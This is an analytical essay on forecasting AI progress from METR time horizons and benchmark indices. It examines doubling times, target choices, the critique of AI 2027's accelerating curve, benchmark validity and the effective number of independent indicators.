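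Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest score reduces the effect of an error in that score. The end of the line rises by 0.46 doublings instead of a full one, and the forecast is 16.4 months. But a real jump in ability then also counts for less than half its size. Refitting the line without the newest model shows the whole effect of its score, but can also remove the only sign of a change, as with o3.

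*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* questions whether Opus 4.6 could be about a year ahead of the trend. It notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. If the measurements can't separate those two models, they are too imprecise to support a growth rate calculated from two or three recent ones.

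### Moving the target

Forecasters can measure the current level and the growth rate, even if poorly, but they have to choose the target. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which brings the forecast date forward by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

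Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes is a convenient starting point for comparing the two changes:

| Target | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 68 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 59 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 43 months |

The faster growth rate shortens the wait by 16 to 18 months and the lower target by 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. Even the earliest date, September 2029, is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. The project's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, which presumably explains much of the difference.

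Kokotajlo said he lowered the target because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Opus 4.6 had also raised the current level, and its score was among the new results behind the faster growth estimate. It therefore influenced all three numbers in the formula, and an analyst who removed its score from METR's data but kept the new target would remove only part of its influence.

The target also includes a required success rate. Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% is about ten times its horizon at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings, which would take more than 14 months at 131 days per doubling. A target of one month also depends on how "month" is defined. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update used a doubling time of 125 days and got February 2029 for a one-month horizon at 80% success. At that rate, starting from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes and using a work month of 167 hours, the formula gives July 2028.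 Using a calendar month of 730 hours would add 2.1 doublings, or about nine months.

The type of task can matter more than any of these choices. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, more than it takes to get from 12 hours to a work month. If it applies to Opus 4.6, the model's horizon on such tasks is already longer than a month. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement like METR's, but it shows why a target in hours is incomplete unless it specifies the type of task.

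### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

The date formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. One forecast that dropped this assumption accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecast simulated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

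In one of their two models, they extrapolated METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes. They gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whatever the starting level. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a target of a trillion years, the curve would reach the target before the end of 2029.

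This property of the accelerating curve can make a forecast look robust to the choice of target. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, chose targets of ten years and one and a half months, respectively. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, their dates would be 28 months apart. On the accelerating curve, they are less than 8 months apart, before any extra speed-up from AI-assisted research. An analyst who varied only the target would conclude that it hardly matters, but this is a result of the assumed curve. The check should instead vary the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks, because at 5% the limit rises from 45 months to 90.

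The original simulation kept both the 10% and the starting horizon fixed. titotal also found that the simulation's "exponential" version sped up, because every curve included a boost from AI-assisted research. Running that boost backwards implied that research had accelerated since 2022 by much more than the 3 to 30% that Jurkovic himself had estimated.

titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique ends with six curves, from one that reaches a superhuman coder in less than a year to one that never does. titotal endorses none of them, and some fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore certain data points.

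Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes, including a widely shared graph that didn't represent their model, and awarded titotal $500. They kept their main conclusion. Lifland's revised models had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, with a 25 to 40% chance still of arrival by the end of 2027. He argued that acceleration is most plausible at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought a forecast has to include important influences even where no data exist to test them.

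Outside readers were divided along similar lines. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying the simulation. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the disagreement is about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much.

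titotal's objection to the particular curve is convincing, since so much of the result followed from a number without a measurement behind it. But it doesn't make a constant doubling time correct. Lifland's argument concerns tasks of years and centuries, and METR's longest task took 30 hours, so the data can neither support nor refute it.

The forecasts have since moved in both directions. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027. The comparison exaggerates the change, because 2027 was the date in the scenario, not the group's median. Kokotajlo said that their timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". In an update a few months later, Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032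 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's also moved earlier. In the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the group had more confidence in its model and evidence.

### Four curves that agree about the past

titotal compared curves mostly by eye. A later Bayesian reanalysis of METR's enlarged dataset tested them more formally. It estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, and let average ability follow one of four paths over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth of the horizon), a quadratic curve, a power law or a curve that levels off. The analyst compared how well each version predicted results that it had not used.

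The four curves had nearly the same *Brier score*, about 0.067. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the actual result, counted as 0 or 1. But the curves' forecasts differed greatly. The quadratic and the power law reached a one-month horizon sooner than the straight line, and the curve that levels off almost never reached it.

A member of METR's team objected that the comparison left out models from before 2023, and expected that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period. The analyst added the older models and found that the four curves still fit about equally well. However, the longer series has a visible bend that none of these smooth curves follows well, so their fits may be similar partly because they are all poor there.

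Good predictions for held-out tasks don't show which curve to extrapolate, because the held-out tasks come from the same years as the rest. A curve can predict how GPT-5 does on a missing task and still predict poorly for a model released in 2028. Choosing between the curves requires later data or an argument about what drives progress.

The reanalysis also compared two definitions of an 80% horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a model may have an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length but a much lower chance on a task drawn at random from that length. The two definitions gave horizons about ten times apart, but for a target of 125 work years, an even mix of the two accelerating curves gave June 2030 under one definition and April 2031 under the other. On the exponential curve, the dates were about 1.7 years apart.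 The current level mattered less when growth was accelerating, as in the dispute over *AI 2027*.

### Letting the trend bend

If a series has a bend, the forecaster can fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. A computer tries each possible breakpoint, fits both slopes and keeps the breakpoint with the smallest total squared error. The forecast then extends only the second line.

Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in their index in April 2024. Leading models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as much. That ratio is just below the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Anthropic reports a similar ratio of slopes for the AECI.

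For the gain of 1.65 units that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from October 2025, the choice of slope matters a great deal:

| Trend | Units per year | Date of a 1.65-unit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakpoint | 0.352 | mid-2030 |
| One line through all the data | 0.55 | October 2028 |
| After the breakpoint | 0.689 | early 2028 |

Searching for a breakpoint makes a difference in slopes look more impressive than it is. In any noisy series, some date will divide the data into a slower and a faster part, and the search picks the date that fits best. This helps explain why the false alarm rate was high when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Noise also delays the detection of real changes. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from 0.5 to 4 times its usual level,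 while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The April breakpoint came several months before reasoning models, the usual explanation for the speed-up. The procedure can misplace a break by a few months, so the gap isn't strong evidence against that explanation, but it is a reason not to rely too much on the exact date.

Even if the break is real, we don't know how long the new rate will last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost to the time horizon in 2024 and 2025, after which growth would slow again. A forecaster who extends the second line assumes that the growth rate won't change again, even though it has already changed once. Publishing the dates from all the slopes, as in the table above, at least shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

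### Whether the units mean anything

Ho and colleagues thought their breakpoint was consistent with the faster growth since 2024 that METR had found. In 2026, a critic of both measures argued from the units of the index that the same artefact might explain both speed-ups.

Index points have no natural size. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability under the S-curve, and so is a rise from 50% to 73%. A slightly different curve would give different distances and could fit the scores about as well. So the data show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them is partly a modelling choice.

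The choice of scale affects extrapolation because a trend can be straight in one unit and curved in another. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the target is 4. A straight line reaches the target after one more year. If another analyst squares the scale, the models have capabilities of 1, 4 and 9, and the target becomes 16. The average gain is now 4 a year, so a straight line from the last model takes a year and nine months to reach the same target. The straight line fits the squared scores worse, which is a reason to prefer the first scale, but an analyst with a short, noisy series may not notice the worse fit.

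The critic also suggested that steady progress could look like acceleration because the tests had changed. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do especially well. On average, these benchmarks distinguish between models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite changes in a similar way between its very short tasks and the longer HCAST tasks, and leading models passed that point at about the time their measured progress sped up.

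Parts of this criticism have good replies. Ho and colleagues obtained a similar fit without the S-curve. The critic agreed that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend if all benchmarks share the same curve, and objected mainly to the assumption that they do. Epoch AI also found the acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's series, but not in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The critic sees this pattern as evidence that the acceleration is an artefact, because WeirdML is a single test that separates models less sharply.

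One reader suggested refitting the index with other curves and scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. The critic expected the acceleration to survive both tests, perhaps slightly weakened in the second, and said that this wouldn't confirm it. Failing the tests would be much stronger evidence against the acceleration than passing them would be for it. Nobody seems to have run them yet. The critic's explanation predicts the same results as a real acceleration, which makes it hard to refute and should lower confidence in it somewhat.

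The dispute over units matters less for a forecast in hours of human work, because exponential growth that takes the horizon to 167 hours on a certain day does so whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. If METR's speed-up came from the switch to longer tasks, the faster rate could still be the right one to extend, because future models will also be tested on long tasks. A speed-up caused by that switch would therefore cast less doubt on the forecast date than on the claim that AI research sped up in 2024. The forecast could still be thrown off by another change in the task set, for instance if METR adds much longer tasks that separate models more or less sharply than HCAST does.

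### Reporting all the combinations

To report results from several levels, rates and curves, a forecaster can use a *multiverse analysis*, which means listing the defensible options for every choice and calculating the forecast for every combination. A *specification curve* plots these forecasts from lowest to highest and marks the options that produced each one. Readers can then see the range of forecasts and which choice is responsible for it.

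The four estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon below come from METR's own robustness checks, described earlier. Combining them with the three growth rates gives 12 dates for a horizon of 167 hours:

| Current level | 89 days | 131 days | 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h (standard fit) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 8 h 20 min (shared slope) | February 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
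| 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | March 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 5 h 36 min (private tasks, shared slope, error correction) | April 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |

The 12 dates span 20 months. All the dates at the fastest growth rate come before those at the middle rate, which all come before those at the slowest. A specification curve would show three separate blocks, one for each growth rate, so further work on the current level can't resolve most of the disagreement.

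Eight of the 12 dates are in 2027, but that proportion isn't a probability, because the combinations share nearly all their data and aren't equally plausible. Three of the four levels are corrections in the same direction, so the table leans towards later dates. Adding another fast growth rate would make it lean towards earlier ones without any new evidence. Some combinations are also slightly inconsistent, because the lower rows use a corrected level for Opus 4.6 but growth rates from uncorrected horizons.

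A deeper objection is that someone has to decide which options are reasonable. The table includes only exponential curves. Adding the curve that levels off would make one of the results "never", and adding strong acceleration would make others earlier than any in the table. An analyst can narrow the range by leaving such options out, and an opponent can make every forecast look worthless by adding implausible ones. Listing the options before calculating any results prevents either of them from choosing options for their effect. Asking a critic to add to the list is better still, since titotal's six curves covered a wider range than the forecast titotal criticised, though neither step guarantees that the list includes what will happen.

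### Testing a method on its own past

Past forecasts can give a reason to trust one combination over another. In a *walk-forward test*, the analyst picks a past date, fits the method using only the data available then, and compares its forecast with what followed. The analyst then moves the date forward and repeats.

The condition about available data is easy to break, because METR has since revised its old scores. Take a very simple method, a straight line on the logarithmic scale from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to o3, released in April 2025. The aim is to predict the level of Opus 4.5 seven months later:

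| Scores used | GPT-4 | o3 | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 5.4 min | 94 min | 6.1 months | about 210 min | 289 min |
| Enlarged suite | 3.5 min | 121 min | 4.9 months | about 325 min | 320 min |

A forecaster using the original suite in April 2025 would have been almost half a doubling too low. The forecast looks nearly perfect with the enlarged suite, but that suite didn't exist yet. A walk-forward test on today's version of the data can therefore make a method look better than it was. This example is also only one test of one simple method, and the measured horizons are uncertain.

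Ho and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they extrapolated from September 2024, a date they chose as a near-worst case. The small error is therefore encouraging, but the test covers only one year, and their main forecast covers three. Testing a three-year forecast takes three years of later data. Starting a new test every month doesn't help much, because tests that begin a month apart share nearly all of the same history.

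Published forecasts avoid the problem of revised data because nobody can refit them later. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published their forecasts. Their long-run doubling time of seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth, and a doubling time of four months, close to their faster trend, would have given 4.8-fold growth.

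In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, they would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. This agrees with the project's own statement that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 at that pace.

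That date is sensitive to the score. At 80% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months become 29 and the date is September 2027. At 50%, they become 46 and the date is February 2029. The group was also grading its own predictions, and a single percentage depends on which predictions the group counts and how it weighs them. Progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so real progress would have to speed up too to stay at 65% of the scenario's pace. We can't tell from the early, slower part of the scenario whether that will happen.

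## Comparison with other indicators

To find a flaw shared by all of a benchmark's scores, a forecaster needs to compare them with an indicator produced in a different way, such as a benchmark with other kinds of tasks, a company's revenue or a survey of firms. Refitting, rescoring or re-extrapolating the same scores can't reveal such a flaw. If the two indicators agree, how much this supports the forecast depends on how different they really are.

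### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) called for two kinds of evidence that a test measures the trait it is named for. *Convergent evidence* shows that different measures of the same trait agree, and *discriminant evidence* shows that measures of different traits do not.

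Three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. So the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Two measures can also agree because they share a method. In another of the studies that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were probably rating how much they liked someone. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted analysts to measure several traits, each by several methods, so that they could separate the effect of the trait from that of the method.

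Independence between methods is a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only that a measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it is valid. Two coding benchmarks that run automatic tests on short, self-contained tasks are close to the first case. A coding benchmark and a count of finished software products are closer to the second.

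### A test on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied both ideas to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labeled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings because of how models formatted their answers. They then calculated how closely the model rankings agreed for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

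The capability benchmarks passed the convergent half of the test but mostly failed the discriminant half. Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they often agreed just as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks. Only summarization was distinct. Results on single questions led to the same conclusion. Desai and colleagues predicted these results once with a shared ability for both benchmarks in a pair and once with a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised predictive accuracy by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

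Many safety benchmarks lacked convergent validity, with correlations near or below zero between tests that supposedly measure the same thing. That may be because a concept such as bias has several unrelated parts. Some of these tests also seem to measure something else. BBQ, a common bias test, includes questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, when the text only mentions that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

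Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched against a key by a program, and free answers graded by a language model. In a regression on all pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

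Checking one model-graded benchmark against another may be a weak test of a forecast, because the judge models may give higher scores to the same writing style. If new models learn to write in that style, both scores will rise without any gain in ability.

Every task in the study was a single question and answer, so it doesn't cover agents, the subject of most of the forecasts discussed here. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts, so reasoning and knowledge could be distinct skills that companies happen to improve at the same time. Their main results did hold separately for models from before and after October 2024.

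### How much agreement between benchmarks proves

A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 across the benchmark pairs in its collection, with 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. These figures look like strong convergent evidence and weak discriminant evidence.

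Epoch AI warns that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. METR's series, for example, runs from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Rankings are more likely to differ between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

If release date explains a share A of the variation in scores on one benchmark and a share B on another, the two will correlate at √(A × B) even if they have nothing else in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a straight-line time trend explains 47% of the variation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two benchmarks with trends like these would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58 if all they shared was that newer models do better.

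Krakauer reports that removing the time trend lowered the mean correlation among five benchmarks, across 19 models, from 0.82 to 0.71. The real fall may be larger, because 0.82 is also his average for a wider set of eight benchmarks. Even so, among models of the same age, a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

Zhu made a similar adjustment to the 12 benchmarks in his snapshot, which had a mean correlation of 0.79. When he reduced the scores to three factors, as in his prediction test, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. After he adjusted every score for release date, it accounted for 59.6%. With only 96 model configurations, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a decrease of 33 points to an increase of 5.

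*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that one factor explains 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

Like release date, model size can make indicators agree. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the common factors in benchmark data are often just proxies for the number of parameters. This is hard to check for current leading models because companies mostly don't publish their models' parameter counts.

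When benchmarks are highly correlated, a new model that outscores its predecessor on one will probably do so on the others. High correlations don't establish a growth rate, however, because the rate can change a lot while the ranking stays almost the same, as in the price index that Zhu cites. To check a growth rate, the forecaster has to compare it with growth rates on other indicators.

### What remains without the common factor

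If one general ability fully explained benchmark scores, subtracting it would leave only noise. Krakauer subtracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between his five benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interprets this as specialization that general ability had masked.

The negative correlations are weak evidence for that, because the subtraction produces them. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so after the subtraction each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero, and if some are positive, others must be negative. For five equally variable benchmarks, the mean correlation between remainders then has to be −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

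After adjustment for release date, scores on the two harder tests of mathematics and science were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and writing short programs (0.53). But the sample included only 19 models, and a standard statistical test found no significant second component in the adjusted data.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined a larger set of benchmarks and found a first component that accounts for about half of the variation and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

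The essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and companies work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

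Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because the skills they measure depend on a shared general ability, or because companies train for all of those skills. The difference matters most when forecasting a skill that companies haven't trained for, such as managing a research group. If there is a shared ability, rising scores in coding and mathematics are good evidence that AI will also improve at that skill. If the scores rise together because of training choices, they are evidence only about companies' priorities, and twenty benchmarks that agree add little to one. An unusual benchmark that no company has targeted could help distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

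A 2026 extension of the ECI gives each model four scores instead of one. The scores measure fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. These labels were chosen after seeing which benchmarks define each axis. The extension also places groups of people on the same axes, from average adults to committees of experts. The forecasts differ by axis, whereas a forecaster with only one index would have had to give one date for all of them. On scientific knowledge, leading models have probably passed every human group. On agentic tasks, the trend passes a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, it reaches a single expert in spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028.

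The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the fit found different axes unless extra assumptions were added. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new models usually improve on earlier ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs leading models were still below the average person on puzzles. The evidence for more than one dimension is therefore stronger than the evidence for the order in which models pass human levels.

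### Counting independent indicators

Ten indicators that agree count as ten separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose n indicators each estimate the same quantity, such as the rate of AI progress. Each has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

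s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

The average of m independent indicators has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent indicators:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

With ten indicators and r = 0.7, m is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of such indicators is equivalent to more than 1.43 independent ones.

| Number of indicators | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
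|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

Two indicators whose errors correlate at r = 0.2 are more informative together than any number of indicators whose errors correlate at r = 0.7. A forecaster with limited time should therefore look for one indicator with different sources of error rather than five more benchmarks of the same type.

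The r in the formula is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors. Epoch AI's 0.73 is the wrong value for r because it is a correlation between scores, which also correlate because they both respond to real ability. Scores on two flawless benchmarks would have a correlation of 1 even though neither benchmark had any errors.

If real ability accounts for 80% of the variation on each of two benchmarks and their errors are unrelated, their scores correlate at 0.8. The scores also correlate at 0.8 if ability accounts for only 60% and the errors correlate at 0.5 because both benchmarks use the same judge (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). The correlation between scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though with ten benchmarks the effective number of independent benchmarks is 10 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

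One way to estimate r is to calculate what each indicator predicted at several earlier dates, subtract what happened, and see whether the indicators were wrong in the same direction. Few such dates exist so far, so any estimate will be rough. The forecaster can also consider what could make all the indicators wrong together. For example, a slowdown in the growth of computing power would make every extrapolated benchmark too optimistic, even if the benchmarks' scoring errors are independent. For this reason, r is probably higher for forecasts several years ahead than for today's measurements.

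### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR checked its own time-horizon series against other benchmarks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated how long a person takes to do each task in nine existing benchmarks, then calculated time horizons mostly from scores that others had already published.

Growth rates were fairly similar across domains. On science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, leading models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. METR's series was doubling about every four months at the time, in the middle of that range. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

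On OSWorld and WebArena, where a model has to operate ordinary computer programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the first group, though they grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling these domains were nearly two years behind. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Such a problem can disappear quickly once companies work on it, but until then it can hold back everything else.

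The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software also grew at a different rate, with only 0.6 doublings a year. At that pace, the 3.8 doublings between 12 hours and a work month would take more than six years. The comparison is loose because METR had to use a different method for driving, but driving was also the only domain with data that didn't come from benchmarks.

The exercise supports extrapolating METR's growth rate to other intellectual tasks, at least those a computer can score, but it is evidence against applying METR's level to jobs in general. If a job requires both writing software and clicking through websites, the shorter of the two horizons determines when AI can do all of it.

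The benchmarks agree on growth rates, but their estimates are not fully independent, because the same companies' models appear in most of the data and METR fitted similar curves throughout. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it also assumed a slope of 0.6, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. If all the tasks on a benchmark were equally long, a rise in score from 50% to 90% would then count as 3.7 doublings. If the true slope were 1.2, the rise would be only 1.8 doublings, and progress would look twice as fast as it was. METR found that this assumption did overstate progress on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems for which it also had detailed results.

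Some of the human times were also rough estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on practice questions. The approach failed for some tasks. Questions about longer videos were barely harder for models, so a time horizon for video would have meant little. METR warns that any single domain's result is noisy and that people may create benchmarks mainly in areas where progress is about to happen. If they do, nine benchmarks could all show fast growth because nobody had built one for an area where progress is slower.

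### A prediction made in advance

Publishing a prediction before the result is known prevents an analyst from choosing whichever comparison of two series happens to fit. In spring 2026, before METR had released a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the statistician Alexander Barry predicted it in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. He read models' AECI scores off Anthropic's published chart and fitted a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. The line predicted horizons for Mythos Preview of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

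As Barry pointed out, the first number was beyond what METR's suite could reliably measure, but the second was within range. METR tested an early version of the model, and Blockchain News gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. Barry's prediction was 1.8 times the reported figure, or about 0.8 doublings too high.

Whether that is a good prediction depends on the alternatives. On the day Anthropic announced the model, a commenter used its score on a single benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to estimate its METR horizons. Another alternative is a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes, two months earlier. Nobody published the two extrapolations below in advance, but they use doubling times that METR had published in January. Those doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so the calculation assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast.

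| Basis | 80% horizon | Compared with METR's 3 h 06 min |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified alone | 11 h | 3.5 times too long |
| AECI (Barry) | 5 h 30 min | 1.8 times too long |
| Trend, doubling every 89 days | 1 h 53 min | 1.6 times too short |
| Trend, doubling every 131 days | 1 h 37 min | 1.9 times too short |

The composite index, the AECI, did much better than the single benchmark, on which Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, close to the ceiling. But it did no better than the trend line, which is based only on the model's release date. The AECI correctly put Mythos Preview well above the trend but overstated the gap.

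The prediction tests convergence, meaning whether a relationship between two indicators that held for earlier models also holds for a new one. The result is mixed. The test can't show whether either indicator is a good guide to what AI can do at work, since both could be wrong in the same way. One model is a very small sample. Part of the prediction error may come from differences between the early version of the model and the one Anthropic scored, or from noise in METR's measurement. Barry also noticed that Anthropic set the scale slightly wrong in the first version of its chart and corrected it in the next.

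A close fit to past models does little to guarantee an accurate forecast. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) also related an aggregate of benchmark scores to METR's horizons before the result came out. Its fit to 14 reasoning models had an R² of 0.977, and it predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Barry's prediction was two and a half times as long, although both fits match past models almost perfectly. The difference comes from the index each forecast used and how far beyond the earlier data it placed the new model.

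### Indicators outside benchmarks

Indicators from companies and the economy are useful for this kind of check because their sources of error differ from those of benchmarks. But they respond late, and to many things other than capability.

The first effects usually appear in code. Some AI companies track the share of their *merged code* (code accepted into their products or internal tools) that AI wrote. This share measures how much writing people delegate and accept, and it lags a new model only by the days or weeks that staff need to adopt the tool and review its work. But it depends on how a company counts code that a person and a model wrote together, how wordy the model's code is, and how strict the reviewers are. It can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If people write 20 lines and AI writes 80, the share is 80%. If AI then writes 180 while people still write 20, it is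 90%. Because the share can't exceed 100%, a straight-line extrapolation soon becomes meaningless.

Developer output is more relevant to forecasts of faster AI research. Analysts can count code changes, finished features or released products per developer, though later stages are likely to show a longer lag and a smaller effect. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to release a product and AI makes coding three times as fast, total time falls by about 27% and output rises by about 36%, not 200%. An indicator based on code written would therefore show a much larger gain than one based on releases, and both could be correct. Staffing, deadlines and project choice also affect output, and the most productive developers may be the first to use new tools. Giving randomly chosen developers access would separate the effect of AI from these differences.

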